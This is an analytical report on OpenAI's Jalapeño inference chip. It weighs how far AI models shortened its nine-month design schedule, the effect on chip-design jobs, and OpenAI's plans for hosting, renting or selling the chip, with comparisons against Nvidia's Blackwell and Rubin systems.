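A fourfold speed-up of all the front-end work would be extraordinary, and the figure may be too high. It compares nine months from the first RTL with a baseline that may well start at the concept. Jalapeño took 12 months from concept to tape-out. Using that figure leaves six months for the front end instead of three, which reduces the required speed-up from fourfold to twofold.

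Overlap between the stages also matters. Broadcom did not have to wait for the last line of RTL before trying out a layout, and OpenAI's engineers were testing layouts while they were still changing the logic. The general relationship is:

total time = front-end time + back-end time − overlap

For a total of nine months, and a front end that would normally take 12, different assumptions give very different answers:

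| Back-end time | Overlap | Front-end time | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 3 months | 4.0 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.0 times |
| 4 months | None | 5 months | 2.4 times |
| 4 months | 2 months | 7 months | 1.7 times |

Ordinary projects also overlap these stages, so a proper calculation would include that overlap in the baseline. Still, a team could achieve much of the reduction to nine months by running the stages in parallel and having an experienced partner do the layout. Quick iterations probably made the overlap easier to manage, so some of the time it saved may also be due to AI.

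OpenAI has published one figure for how fast its models improve circuits. In the AMD work it described in November 2026, the models achieved what OpenAI calls a year of conventional progress in under five months, according to Tom's Hardware, a speed-up of at least 2.4 times. If the models had sped up all of Jalapeño's front-end work by 2.4 times, that work would have taken five months instead of 12, and six months of layout would have brought the total to 11 months.

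Even that probably overstates AI's contribution. The AMD engineers were improving existing circuits, by up to 14% in power, performance and area for the graphics chip, which is different from finishing a new design sooner. The Jalapeño team also had much weaker models in 2025.

A more direct estimate comes from Brockman, who said experts would have needed another month to find the models' area savings. That does not necessarily mean the models took a month off the schedule, because a project's length depends on its critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. Finding the savings by hand would have delayed tape-out by a month if the arithmetic circuits were on that path, but not at all if verifying some other block was going to take just as long anyway.

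The team could also have skipped the extra optimization and taped out a slightly weaker chip on the same date. OpenAI says the smaller circuits let it fit in more computing power "on schedule", which suggests that the optimization improved the chip rather than finishing it sooner. The month Brockman cites is therefore evidence that AI saved effort, but it accounts for little, if any, of the six to 12 months. The larger savings would have to come from the hundreds of ordinary changes that engineers made, tested and threw away in 2025, and OpenAI has not said how much time AI saved on those changes.

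### Other reasons for the speed

All About Industries' *Jalapeño OpenAI and Broadcom Unveil First Jointly Developed AI Chip* suggests that the nine-month schedule probably also depended on Broadcom's experience with ASICs, its manufacturing connections and the reuse of existing designs. Reuse cannot explain the whole schedule, since most of Jalapeño's RTL was new. But the parts OpenAI reused were interfaces, which are slow and risky to develop from scratch, so they may have saved more time than their share of the code suggests.

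Futurum Group puts more weight on packaging. Broadcom spent a decade developing its packaging methods, much of it on Google's TPUs, and Futurum argues that a new chip cannot tape out in nine months unless a manufacturing platform is already in place. Its main example is a platform that Broadcom delivered in December 2024, which stacks chips face to face. Ho's team deliberately avoided 3D stacking, so Broadcom's experience with the older method of placing a compute die and its memory side by side is more relevant.

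Broadcom's help may have been necessary for the nine-month schedule without being the reason this project was faster than others. Google has had Broadcom's help for years. If Google's chips took the usual 18 to 24 months, Broadcom's expertise explains how a newcomer could keep up with the industry, but not why OpenAI was faster.

Infobae reports that OpenAI's team averaged fewer than 100 people during development. Small teams spend less time on coordination, since 100 people form 4,950 possible pairs and 300 people form 44,850. Shan and colleagues call the team "cracked", slang for exceptionally skilled, and Ho had spent years on Google's TPU. It's unclear whether AI allowed OpenAI to manage with fewer people or a small group of experts was simply fast. The head count is also a poor measure of total effort unless it includes Broadcom's engineers.

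Money can shorten some tasks. A company can pay for more servers and software licences to run more simulations at once, or buy an interface design instead of developing one. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI "spent a bunch of money", without breaking the sum down. But they note that Meta and Microsoft have been working on AI chips for much longer, and in their view those programmes have not yet succeeded. Neither company is short of money, so a large budget is not enough.

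Avoiding 3D stacking and co-packaged optics removed two likely sources of delay. In a stacked chip, heat from one layer has to escape through another, and signals between layers have to arrive on time in both. Optics inside the package add lasers or optical fibres that the team has to align and test. A problem with the stacking or the optics can delay a chip even after its logic is finished.

Some parts of Jalapeño's design were risky, however. Its compute die is about as large as a factory can print, and Shan and colleagues count it among the earliest chips to use HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, after those of Nvidia and AMD. Ho's team seems to have chosen its risks carefully, a skill good architects had long before Codex existed.

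Having no earlier chip may also have helped. Ho presents the lack of existing code as a handicap that makes the schedule more impressive. Shan and colleagues suggest it could have been an advantage, because OpenAI did not have to support older software or keep the new chip compatible with an old one. Both are probably right about different parts of the work, since writing everything from scratch takes longer but architects can settle disagreements faster when they have no existing customers to support.

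Finally, a team can reach tape-out sooner by leaving some improvements for the next revision. The more efficient B0 was in the factory by late August 2026, up to 18 months after the first RTL. Other companies revise their chips too, so comparing B0's 18 months with their first tape-outs would be unfair. But if OpenAI accepted a less efficient A0 to get chips into the lab early, part of the nine-month schedule came from postponing improvements.

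### How Ho and outside analysts divide the credit

Ho claims less for AI than some of the coverage does. He attributes the new baseline to "a very talented team with the help of AI", which gives the team at least as much credit as AI. He also told Tom's Hardware that he would not promise nine months for a chip with harder technology, only that it would go faster than it would without AI models. This implies that some of the speed came from the choice of technology.

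Shan and colleagues are more enthusiastic, but their argument is hard to follow. They write that the timelines show AI really is speeding up chip design, but also that the result "comes as no surprise" given OpenAI's spending, pragmatic decisions and strong team. If those three things make a very fast schedule unsurprising, the schedule is weak evidence that AI sped up the work. It would be strong evidence only if a team with the same advantages but no AI would have been unlikely to match it, and the first TPU suggests that such teams can be quick.

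Futurum Group thinks AI agents shorten the checking and optimization loops that usually take up most of a schedule. But its analyst argues that the nine months also required OpenAI's knowledge of its own workloads and Broadcom's industrial capabilities, and that if any of the three were missing, the schedule would probably move back towards the usual length. In the analyst's view, Jalapeño proves that nine months is possible, but not that other companies could match it.

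Futurum's position seems the most reasonable. AI probably saved the team some months, because so much of the front-end work was repeated changes and tests that models could speed up even in 2025. AI is much less likely to have saved most of the six to 12 months by itself. To do that, early models would have had to make the front-end work go about twice as fast throughout, with no contribution from the team's other advantages.

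### What would separate the causes

One finished project gives one duration, and many combinations of causes could have produced it. Causes can also strengthen each other. Here is an invented example, in months from concept to tape-out:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 18 | 16 |
| Expert team | 15 | 12 |

AI saves the ordinary team two months and the expert team three, perhaps because experts can tell more quickly which of a model's suggestions are good. The expert team with AI finishes six months earlier than the ordinary team without it. AI accounts for two of those six months if it is added before the experts and three if it is added after them. So even someone who knew all four numbers could not give a single correct percentage for AI. For Jalapeño, only the time for the expert team with AI is known.

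OpenAI has not given the exact date of the RTL freeze but could easily do so. The date would split the nine months into the period when the logic was still changing and the period when Broadcom was finishing the layout. A freeze in May would mean the front end was very fast, while one in September would mean much of the speed came from overlapping the two stages and completing the layout quickly. Broadcom knows how long the same steps took on its other customers' chips. A comparison would show whether Jalapeño's layout was unusually fast, although those customers might not want their schedules published.

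OpenAI presumably also has records of every code change and Codex session. It could use them to compare how long blocks took when engineers used AI heavily and when they hardly used it. The comparison could mislead, because engineers probably used AI most on the blocks best suited to it, and those might have gone quickly anyway.

An experiment on a later chip could avoid that problem. OpenAI could take 40 blocks of similar size, let engineers use AI on a randomly chosen 20, and record how long each block took to pass its tests and meet its targets for speed and area. Combined with a chart of which blocks had to wait for which others, the results would give a fair estimate of how many months AI took off the schedule. But the experiment would risk delaying the chip, since engineers couldn't use Codex on half of the blocks.

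## Whether the project is a model for other engineering teams

Other chip teams can learn from Jalapeño without knowing exactly how many months AI saved. Ho told Tom's Hardware that AI made OpenAI's engineers "super productive" without replacing them. He said that "a smaller team of really good engineers" could work faster and better with plenty of AI, and he recommended this approach for engineering in general.

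The engineers stayed in charge. They chose the architecture, wrote the specifications and decided which of the models' changes to keep, and they used standard tools for the final checks. Tom's Hardware calls the project one of the few clear examples of AI strengthening a human team instead of displacing it.

Ho's claim about productivity has decent support. A team that averaged fewer than 100 people took a very large chip from its first RTL to tape-out in nine months, although Broadcom's engineers did most of the layout. His claim that the team was "smaller" is harder to check, because he did not say how many people he would have needed without AI.

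### Jobs on one team and jobs elsewhere

OpenAI dismissed no chip designers, but it had no established group of them to cut, because it began hiring the team for this project in mid-2024. The number of extra people it would have hired without AI is a better measure of the effect on jobs. Ho's praise for smaller teams implies that OpenAI would have hired more people.

That matters more if other companies follow OpenAI's example. Across the industry:

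engineers employed = number of chip projects × engineers per project

If AI lets a team of 100 do the work of 200, companies have to start twice as many projects to employ the same number of engineers. They would certainly start some more, because cheaper design makes more chips worth building. But if engineers' pay is, say, 40% of a project's budget, and the rest goes on masks, software licences, prototypes and testing, halving the team cuts the total cost by only 20%. A shorter schedule would also attract some projects, since a chip designed around this year's AI models is worth more than one designed around last year's, but the two effects together still seem unlikely to double the number.

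AI companies, at least, still want chip designers. Clive Chan, a key engineer on Jalapeño and OpenAI's second hardware hire, left in June 2026 to join Anthropic's hardware team. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that AI developers are increasingly designing their own chips to cut costs, meet demand and depend less on Nvidia.

This is weak evidence about jobs. The developers would have those reasons to design chips even if AI did not make engineers more productive, so the trend does not show that cheaper design creates work. Chan is also the kind of expert Ho's approach favours, so his move is weak evidence about the prospects of an average verification engineer. Better evidence would compare chip-design vacancies at several levels of experience before and after companies adopted AI agents. OpenAI's figures for Jalapeño do not help much, because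 they measure circuits, kernels and schedules, not how much each engineer produced.

Junior engineers may have the most reason to worry about Ho's approach. It depends on people who can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and engineers usually learn to do that through the routine work that Codex now does, such as writing a block, finding that it fails and working out why. OpenAI could hire people whom other companies had already trained, as it did with Ho. If every company did the same, the supply of experts would eventually shrink.

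### What another team would need

OpenAI's engineers had help that most companies cannot buy. They used internal models before the public could and worked beside the people who build the models Jalapeño will run. In OpenAI's June announcement, Ho said the design drew on "detailed insights from our close collaboration with OpenAI researchers".

That is valuable because a chip takes about two years to go from concept to use. A start-up selling inference chips has to guess which models its customers will be running by then, while Ho's team could ask the researchers. If researchers expect future models to work well with four-bit numbers, for example, the architects can safely give less space to eight-bit circuits, which are about four times as large. A start-up that makes the same choice and guesses wrong may have a fast chip that few customers want.

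Many companies know their own workloads, though. A maker of hearing aids knows what its chip has to do, and its sound engineers may work near its chip designers. Companies that sell chips to many customers would have the most trouble copying this part of OpenAI's method.

OpenAI's advantage in models is more temporary. Now that GPT-6 Astra is public, a team starting a chip can use a better model than OpenAI's engineers had for most of 2025. That model would still be behind OpenAI's current internal ones, which would matter to a direct competitor but probably not to the hearing-aid maker.

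Cost is another difference. OpenAI pays for the computing power when it runs hundreds of agents overnight, while an outside company pays the price OpenAI charges. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* notes that Uber's chief technology officer and an Nvidia executive both said in 2026 that AI cost more than human workers. An expensive agent can still be worth it if it brings a profitable chip to market three months sooner, but it may not be for a cheap chip that sells slowly.

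The design loop is the easiest part to copy. XLS is free, any company can write tests that run in seconds, and engineers can keep a readable reference version of each circuit with any model. These habits would help a team even if its models were mediocre, because they make bad suggestions easy to reject.

Jalapeño's schedule is closer to a record than to the "new baseline" Ho calls it. It comes from one project by an exceptional team, and "baseline" suggests a schedule that an ordinary team can expect to match. Lorica told Ho that first-generation chips are normally "not that great", so Jalapeño was unusual for its performance as well as its schedule. Teams that tried the same approach and produced a poor chip would be less likely to give interviews about it. "Baseline" would be a much better description if one or two companies without OpenAI's advantages also succeeded.

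### The experiments of November 2026

Ho hinted in September that OpenAI would soon show the industry its methods. He mentioned the dozens of start-ups applying AI to chip design and said OpenAI wanted to give its own "take", which would be "very concrete" and not "slideware or vaporware" (products that exist only in presentations). Tom's Hardware guessed that OpenAI might turn its workflow into a product.

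OpenAI and Synopsys confirmed that guess on 30 September, the day the article appeared, by announcing GPT-Synopsys. On 18 November, OpenAI published a more technical account of the circuits its models had improved on Jalapeño and of its experiments on two small processors. OpenAI also reported that AMD had already put some of the models' circuit improvements into a design it sent for manufacturing.

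Both processors in the experiments, PicoRV32 and Ibex, use RISC-V, a free standard that defines the instructions a processor can execute. PicoRV32 is a compact design for FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reprogram after manufacture. Ibex is the embedded processor in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Both are complete but simple processors, of the kind used in appliances and sensors.

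In the main experiment, the models' task was to make the existing processors complete more instructions per second. That rate is the number of instructions completed per clock tick multiplied by the clock speed, and raising one often lowers the other. For example, a processor that takes four ticks per instruction and runs at 400 MHz completes 0.25 × 400 million = 100 million instructions per second. A model could redesign it to start each instruction before the previous one has finished, a method called pipelining. If the new version completes 0.8 instructions per tick but can run at only 300 MHz, it completes 240 million instructions per second, 2.4 times as many as before.

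It is also easier to make mistakes in a pipelined design. Suppose one instruction adds 1 to a number and the next doubles it. Starting from 5, the answer should be 12. If the second instruction reads the number before the first has stored its result, the processor doubles 5 and gets 10. The circuit has to detect this overlap and either wait or pass the new value along directly. OpenAI simulated each design to catch such mistakes.

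Yosys, an open-source synthesis program, estimated the maximum clock speed of each design that passed. IT之家 reports 9,881 scored runs across both processors, two kinds of task and various token budgets.

Newer models generally did better. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest, also cost the least overall, Tom's Hardware reports. GPT-6.1 Sol also outscored GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI ускорила разработку чипов AMD* (2026), a Russian report on the experiments. Jalapeño's team used GPT-5.6 Sol, so these results suggest that other companies can now use better tools than OpenAI had for much of the project.

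The gains are harder to interpret because of the baseline. PicoRV32's designer wanted a compact processor, and OpenAI asked the models for a fast one that could be up to 16 times as large. Any competent engineer could make PicoRV32 much faster with that much extra space. All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from a written specification, partly because they could leave out features and partly because it can be simpler to start again than to turn a compact processor into a fast one.

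Yosys may also overestimate the clock speeds of the larger designs. A processor that has grown several times over has longer wires, so its real clock speed could fall well below an estimate made before layout. According to IT之家, OpenAI suggests making the test more realistic by requiring the models to keep every feature, limiting the area more tightly and checking timing after physical synthesis, when the cells' approximate positions are known.

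Nearly 10,000 runs are plenty to rank five models, but the experiments are much weaker evidence about how models compare with engineers. The post describes OpenAI's results concretely, as Ho promised, but a team that wanted to copy the work would also need to know how many engineers supervised it and how much computing power it used.

### Agents from Synopsys and Cadence

Most chip companies are more likely to get AI agents from the firms that already sell them design tools. In 2020 Synopsys launched DSO.ai, which uses reinforcement learning to search for better tool settings, and in 2023 it added an assistant that answered engineers' questions. The 2026 products go further because their agents can run a tool, read the result and choose the next step.

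Cadence launched its ChipStack AI Super Agent in February 2026 to write and verify chip logic. The software runs on other companies' general-purpose models, including Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron. On 28 September Synopsys announced AgentEngineer, a set of seven agents for verification, layout, analogue circuits and other work. Synopsys said it already had more than 50 customer engagements and planned to make the agents available in late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

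OpenAI's engineers used a setup much like that of these products, with a general model connected to standard tools. The main difference is that the engineers set up the connections themselves. Buying an agent from Synopsys or Cadence saves a company that work, and may help it use AI in layout and verification, where Jalapeño's team relied heavily on Broadcom and established tools. But a customer engagement doesn't show that an agent has helped finish a chip, and neither company has published a result comparable to Jalapeño.

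For GPT-Synopsys, which Synopsys (2026) announced two days after AgentEngineer, OpenAI will instead train a model specifically to use Synopsys's tools. A general model can learn from a manual what a command does, but an expert also recognizes patterns in the output. If a timing report lists 4,000 paths that are too slow, an expert may see at once that a single wrong clock setting explains nearly all of them, while a less experienced user might start fixing the paths one at a time.

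Engineers would give the model a goal, such as meeting a timing target, and review the design once its agents had finished. Synopsys's software would still do the calculations and checks. The two companies will share the revenue, and Synopsys says the service will bundle computing power, the model and tool licences. They have not announced a price or release date, so it is unclear whether small teams could afford it. Those teams would still need someone who knows enough to review the work.

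Some companies may also hesitate because the model will run on the infrastructure of OpenAI, which now designs chips itself. A company working on a competing inference chip would have to send its most valuable secrets there. Synopsys says that the model will not train on customers' data and that customers can control how long the service keeps it. According to Tom's Hardware, the announcement does not specify who will own the designs the model produces, or what happens when a customer's design includes circuits licensed from a third party. Chip designs very often include such circuits, so how quickly companies adopt the service may depend on their lawyers.

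### The second and third generations

Ho has said that Codex alone will not let just anyone build a leading AI chip. Despite the phrase "new baseline", he would not promise that later projects would also take nine months. OpenAI's second chip was approaching tape-out in September 2026 and a third was in development, but Ho doubted that his team would do such fast projects back to back.

One reason is that a small improvement does not justify making a new chip. Ho said he did not want to tape out a chip that was "2% better" than the last one, because that would not justify changing a fleet. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in its data centres, replacing them all with chips that are 2% faster would mean buying 100,000 chips to gain the work of 2,000. Even if OpenAI kept the old chips and bought only the new kind from then on, it would still have to pay for new masks, test the new chip and tune its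 kernels again.

The other reason is that a much better chip usually depends on new technology, such as faster memory or a finer manufacturing process. Ho said the timing of future tape-outs would depend on how mature those technologies were. If new memory arrives every two years, a team that can design a chip in nine months will spend part of those two years waiting for it.

Fast design is still useful in that case, because it lets the team start later. Suppose the next memory will be ready for a tape-out in January 2028. A team that needs 18 months to design a chip has to start by July 2026, whereas one that needs nine can wait until April 2027. AI models change a great deal in those nine months, so the second team will have a much better idea of what its chip will have to run. Alternatively, it could start early and use the extra time to compare several architectures. Either choice could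 lead to a better chip, even if the team doesn't produce chips more often.

OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the second chip's workflow, but the dates suggest that its engineers used newer, better models for the later stages. Ho said in September that his team was moving on to Astra. Most of the chip's logic must have been written by then, so Astra could help mainly with verification, final circuit improvements and timing closure, which are also the jobs Ho has described giving to agents overnight. Earlier models would have helped write the logic.

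The dates also limit how much OpenAI could apply from the first chip to the second. Jalapeño came back from the factory in May, less than five months before OpenAI described its successor as approaching tape-out. Unless the team designed the second chip far faster than the first, it had settled the architecture before it could test a physical Jalapeño chip. The team could still use measurements of Jalapeño to correct assumptions about power or change individual blocks. The third chip can benefit much more, since its architects can study how Jalapeño performs with real users and use Astra from an early stage.

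### Better models and better chips

OpenAI wants this work to lead to better AI as well as a faster design schedule. Its June announcement describes a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure makes computing more efficient, efficient computing supports more capable models, and those models attract customers whose money pays for the next generation of infrastructure. With AI-assisted design, the models also help improve the chips directly. When OpenAI announced its deal with Synopsys, Brockman also said that by helping chip companies build better chips, "we can build better AI".

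In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Sarah Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes a similar cycle that includes software and customers as well as chips. Better software gets more work out of the hardware, better products bring in more use, and OpenAI learns from that use how to improve the whole system.

Jalapeño provides good evidence for some of these links and none yet for others:

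| Link in the loop | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Models help to design a chip | Smaller circuits in working silicon |
| Models help to program the chip | Faster kernels, measured on real chips |
| The chip runs models | Lab tests, with the first deployment due by the end of 2026 |
| The chip leads to better models | None yet |
| Better models help to design the next chip | Higher scores on small processors, and a second chip in progress |

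As for the third link, OpenAI's models got much better between early 2025 and late 2026 on other companies' hardware, since Jalapeño was not yet in service. Models related to GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a version of OpenAI's coding model, had helped build the chip. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark was also one of the first models to run on it, but running a model is different from improving it.

Jalapeño is also an inference chip, so it will not simply take over training new models. It could help with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from many attempts, because generating those attempts is inference. Cheaper inference could also free up money and Nvidia chips for training. But OpenAI would have to deploy many Jalapeño chips before either effect made much difference.

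The whole loop is slow, too. From the first RTL in February 2025 to deployment at the end of 2026 is about 22 months:

9 months of design + 6 months to the first chips + 7 months of testing and preparation = 22 months

Halving the design time would cut the total by about 20%, to 17.5 months. Even if AI could design a chip instantly, 13 months would remain. AI has not shortened the six months between tape-out and the first chips, because a factory builds a modern chip layer by layer, through hundreds of steps that a better language model does not speed up. The chips then need packaging, memory, circuit boards and racks, and a data centre with enough electricity to run them. AI may already have shortened part of the last seven months, because engineers now write kernels faster.

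Improving those kernels is a smaller and much faster cycle than designing a chip. OpenAI says its latest models are speeding up its work optimizing and programming the chip. A model can improve a kernel in a couple of days, and every Jalapeño already installed can run the new version as soon as engineers have tested it. So far, the models have also improved kernels much more than they have improved the arithmetic circuits. For the next year or two, better models will probably improve OpenAI's chips mostly through software.

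## Why the chip stays inside OpenAI and what a wider rollout would take

For now, OpenAI plans to use every Jalapeño for its own work, though it did not design the chip only for its own models. When it unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026, OpenAI described the chip as flexible enough to work with all large language models. That description left open whether anyone else could get one.

In August, Ho told Axios that OpenAI needed the chip so much that "we can't imagine when we would be able to" sell it to anyone else. The company also said it had no plans to offer the chip to others. A month later, Ho told Roach that "you could use it for anybody, honestly", but that OpenAI's own needs came first.

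These answers are compatible because in August Ho was talking about when OpenAI might have chips to spare, and in September about what the chip can do. The September answer doesn't rule out outside use, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to it either.

### Demand, power and research secrets

Ho's main reason is that OpenAI needs the chips itself, and the company's purchases from other chipmakers support this. It already uses chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, which makes very large inference chips. In October 2026, a person familiar with the matter said OpenAI also intended to buy Google's TPUs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026). OpenAI probably has few of its own chips to spare if it is ready to buy them from one of its main competitors.

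Ho also pointed to limits on power. Shan and colleagues write that data-centre power limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does. Suppose OpenAI has 100 megawatts available and can fill them with Jalapeños or with chips that do two-thirds as much work per watt. If it sells the Jalapeños and installs the other chips, it needs 150 megawatts to do the same work. The buyer would have to pay enough to cover the extra 50 megawatts, which OpenAI might not be able to get soon at any price because new grid connections are slow.

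This argument holds only while OpenAI has enough power to run every Jalapeño it receives. If the factory delivered more chips than OpenAI's data centres could run, the company would have a good reason to rent or sell the extras.

Ho's other reason is co-design, which means developing the chip and the models together. To get a chip that suited its models as well from an outside chipmaker, OpenAI would have to share research secrets. That is a strong argument for designing chips in-house but a weaker one for not selling them. A buyer would learn Jalapeño's number formats, memory sizes and network layout, much of which OpenAI has already presented at Hot Chips. Those details wouldn't reveal which models OpenAI's researchers are planning, unless a later chip had circuits that made sense only for an unreleased kind of model.

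Having the chip also helps OpenAI negotiate with suppliers. Friar writes that a credible choice of providers helps the company "maintain pricing discipline", and Jalapeño can give OpenAI that choice even if the company never sells the chip to anyone else.

### Hosted, rented or sold

People can mean quite different things by a wider rollout of Jalapeño:

| Arrangement | Where the chips are | Whose work they do | Position in early December 2026 |
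|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | A partner's data centre | OpenAI's | Planned with Microsoft and other partners |
| Cloud rental | A cloud company's data centre | That of any customer who rents them | Possible at Oracle, but unclear |
| Sale | The buyer's data centre | The buyer's | No plans |

Hosting would spread the chips across more buildings and companies, but OpenAI would still be the only user.

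Microsoft's role appears to be hosting the chips for OpenAI, not renting them to its own customers. In the June announcement, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of "gigawatt scale data centers with Microsoft and other partners". According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*, Broadcom expected Microsoft and other partners to put the first chips to commercial use before 2027. Either statement could also fit a plan to rent out the chips, but OpenAI said in August that deployment would begin within its own compute infrastructure, and Friar lists Microsoft among the companies that supply OpenAI with computing power. Like a ChatGPT user, a Microsoft customer who used an OpenAI model running on Jalapeño would be paying for the model, not renting the chip.

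Oracle's plans are harder to classify. Oracle will add Jalapeño, TPUs and Cerebras chips to its cloud, according to a CNBC report of 27 October 2026 cited in *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (Deutscher, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Oracle Adds OpenAI's ChatGPT, Codex To Business Apps*, which also draws on CNBC, describes the wider range of chips as giving customers more options. If Oracle's ordinary customers can rent Jalapeño, OpenAI has already agreed to the kind of rollout it had no plans for in August.

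Oracle's announcements that day don't support that conclusion. In its release on the TPUs, Oracle promised that customers could choose them in 2027, but it made no such promise about Jalapeño. Its separate release on the OpenAI partnership described new business software at length but did not mention the chip. Nellis's *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings* also lists chips from SambaNova, another maker of inference chips, but not OpenAI's.

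OpenAI is one of Oracle's largest customers. According to NVIDIA, it trained and served GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips at an Oracle site in Abilene, Texas. Oracle's cloud president, Mahesh Thiagarajan, told CNBC that customers such as OpenAI benefit from a choice of accelerators (Blanco, 2026, *Oracle integra ChatGPT y Codex y amplía chips en OCI*). Nellis adds that Oracle's customers themselves increasingly pay for the chips. Jalapeño may therefore be "available" in Oracle's cloud because OpenAI has paid for the chips and uses them there.

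That arrangement seems more likely, at least at first, because it fits what Ho had said only a month earlier. But there is little evidence for it, and Oracle could settle the question by publishing a price for Jalapeño or saying who may rent it.

### How Google opened its TPUs to others

Google also kept its TPU chips to itself at first. It first used them to speed up web search, according to The Straits Times. The chips entered Google's data centres in 2015, and Google began renting them to cloud customers in 2018. The October 2026 deal with Oracle, made when the TPU was in its eighth generation, is the first in which Google supplies the chips to another hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies).

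At Google's pace, OpenAI would start renting out its chips around the end of 2029 and supply them to other clouds in the late 2030s. Google's history is a poor guide to exact dates, because the market for AI chips is far larger now than it was in 2015. But it shows that a company can keep a chip to itself for years and later build a large business on it.

Google also rents TPUs to companies that compete with its own AI models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments are tied to TPUs, according to Anthropic's filing ahead of its planned stock-market listing. Google could use more TPUs for its own models, but it earns money from renting them and shares the cost of developing each generation with outside customers. OpenAI may eventually make the same choice even if it could still use every chip itself.

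Google had two advantages, though. It already ran a cloud business, with data centres, billing and support staff, so it could offer TPUs on its own, whereas OpenAI would probably need a partner such as Oracle or Microsoft. TPUs can also both train and run models, so Google could sell to customers who wanted one kind of chip for both. Jalapeño is for inference only. Ho told Axios in June that OpenAI would try to take its architecture further, and the company said it was considering chips for training.

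### Whether the chip suits other companies' models

The best evidence that Jalapeño could be useful to others comes from tests OpenAI published in August. The tests used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, and the three open-weight models that Codex had helped get running on the chip. They compared Jalapeño with systems that used Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 chips.

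| Model | Compared with | Peak work per watt | Time to complete a request | Top speed for one user, in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times as much | 1.03 s against 1.80 s | 1,459 against 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times as much | 1.65 s against 5.99 s | 700 against 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times as much | 1.56 s against 5.31 s | 694 against 182 |

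DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 come from Chinese companies that had no part in designing the chip, so the results are good evidence for Ho's "anybody" claim. They show that OpenAI's engineers can make other companies' models run fast on Jalapeño, but not that those companies could do it themselves.

OpenAI also published much larger ratios. At 169 tokens per second for each user, Jalapeño did about 104 times as much work per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1 as the GB300 system. But 169 was the Nvidia system's top speed, while Jalapeño was well within its range, and a system usually has to serve very few users at once to reach its top speed. The larger ratio matters to a customer who needs answers that fast, but the ratio of 1.5 to 1.9 at peak throughput is more informative for most large services.

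OpenAI found in internal tests that Jalapeño's lead was even larger on the company's own frontier models, and suggested that the design becomes more valuable as workloads grow. The published results do not show that pattern. Jalapeño's lead in work per watt is smallest on Kimi K2.5, the largest of the three models, and its lead in response time is slightly smaller there than on DeepSeek R1. Three models are too few to establish a trend. But if Jalapeño does best on OpenAI's own models, outside users might gain less from it than OpenAI does.

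OpenAI supplied the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full set of benchmarks. The workload was single requests, which are simpler to serve than long conversations with agents. OpenAI also divided each result by the chip's official power rating, which leaves out the power used by the rest of the data centre. When Shan and colleagues counted all the power a data centre would draw, Jalapeño still outperformed the other chips in their comparison.

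The choice of Blackwell is a bigger weakness, because Jalapeño will compete with the newer Rubin. Shan and colleagues call the Blackwell comparison "somewhat incomplete and unfair". By Nvidia's figures, a Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200 system did at a similarly early stage. Shan and colleagues therefore also compared OpenAI's results with those that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published for Rubin in July, and found that Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt.

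Jalapeño did so without speculative decoding, which the Rubin system used and in which a small, fast method guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. If the main model accepts three out of four guesses, it has produced three tokens in roughly the time it normally needs for one. Shan and colleagues estimate that this cuts the cost per token to between a third and a fifth of what it was, so Jalapeño could improve a good deal once OpenAI adds it. But Rubin's software was also immature, and its results will improve too.

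Jalapeño and Rubin produced almost the same number of tokens per dollar. This matters more to an outside customer than to OpenAI, which buys the chip from Broadcom and avoids Nvidia's higher profit margin. An outside customer would have to pay OpenAI's margin on top of Broadcom's. If that raised the total cost of running the chip by 20%, the customer would get:

1 ÷ 1.20 = 0.83, or about 17% fewer tokens per dollar than OpenAI

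At the August level of performance, that customer would do better with Rubin unless it was short of power, though speculative decoding could reverse that result. Tan gave a more favourable figure in June, saying the chip had roughly halved computing costs in tests compared with the GPUs companies usually use for this work, according to Inc. Russia (2026). He was probably comparing it with Blackwell or older chips. Oracle's customers could rent Rubin systems by late October 2026 and will be able to rent TPUs from 2027, so Jalapeño will have to compete with both by the time anyone outside OpenAI can use it.

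### Software for outside users

An outside company could not simply move a model from an Nvidia chip to Jalapeño. Each new family of models needs its own kernels, and OpenAI runs the models with an internal serving program called Teacup, which Shan and colleagues mention only briefly. A serving program collects requests from many users, groups them for processing and tracks the text of each conversation so far.

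If the customer wanted to run a popular open-weight model, OpenAI could write the kernels once and offer them to everyone. This would be the easiest way to begin, and OpenAI has already done much of the work for three such models.

A company with a secret model would have a harder choice. It could let OpenAI's engineers write the kernels, but it would have to tell them how the model works, and it would be as reluctant to do that as OpenAI is to share its research with an outside chipmaker. Or it could write the kernels itself, but it would then need documentation, a compiler, debugging tools and someone at OpenAI to call when a kernel gave wrong answers, whereas OpenAI's own engineers can ask the people who designed the circuits.

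AI could make this easier. OpenAI plans to offer businesses the larger internal version of Codex that now writes Jalapeño's kernels, according to Shan and colleagues. Customers could use it to write their own kernels. Some engineers would already know Gluon, too, because it can be used to program Nvidia's chips. But customers using OpenAI's coding agent would still have to trust OpenAI with their code. That may be acceptable to a bank running a modified open-weight model, but probably not to Google or Anthropic.

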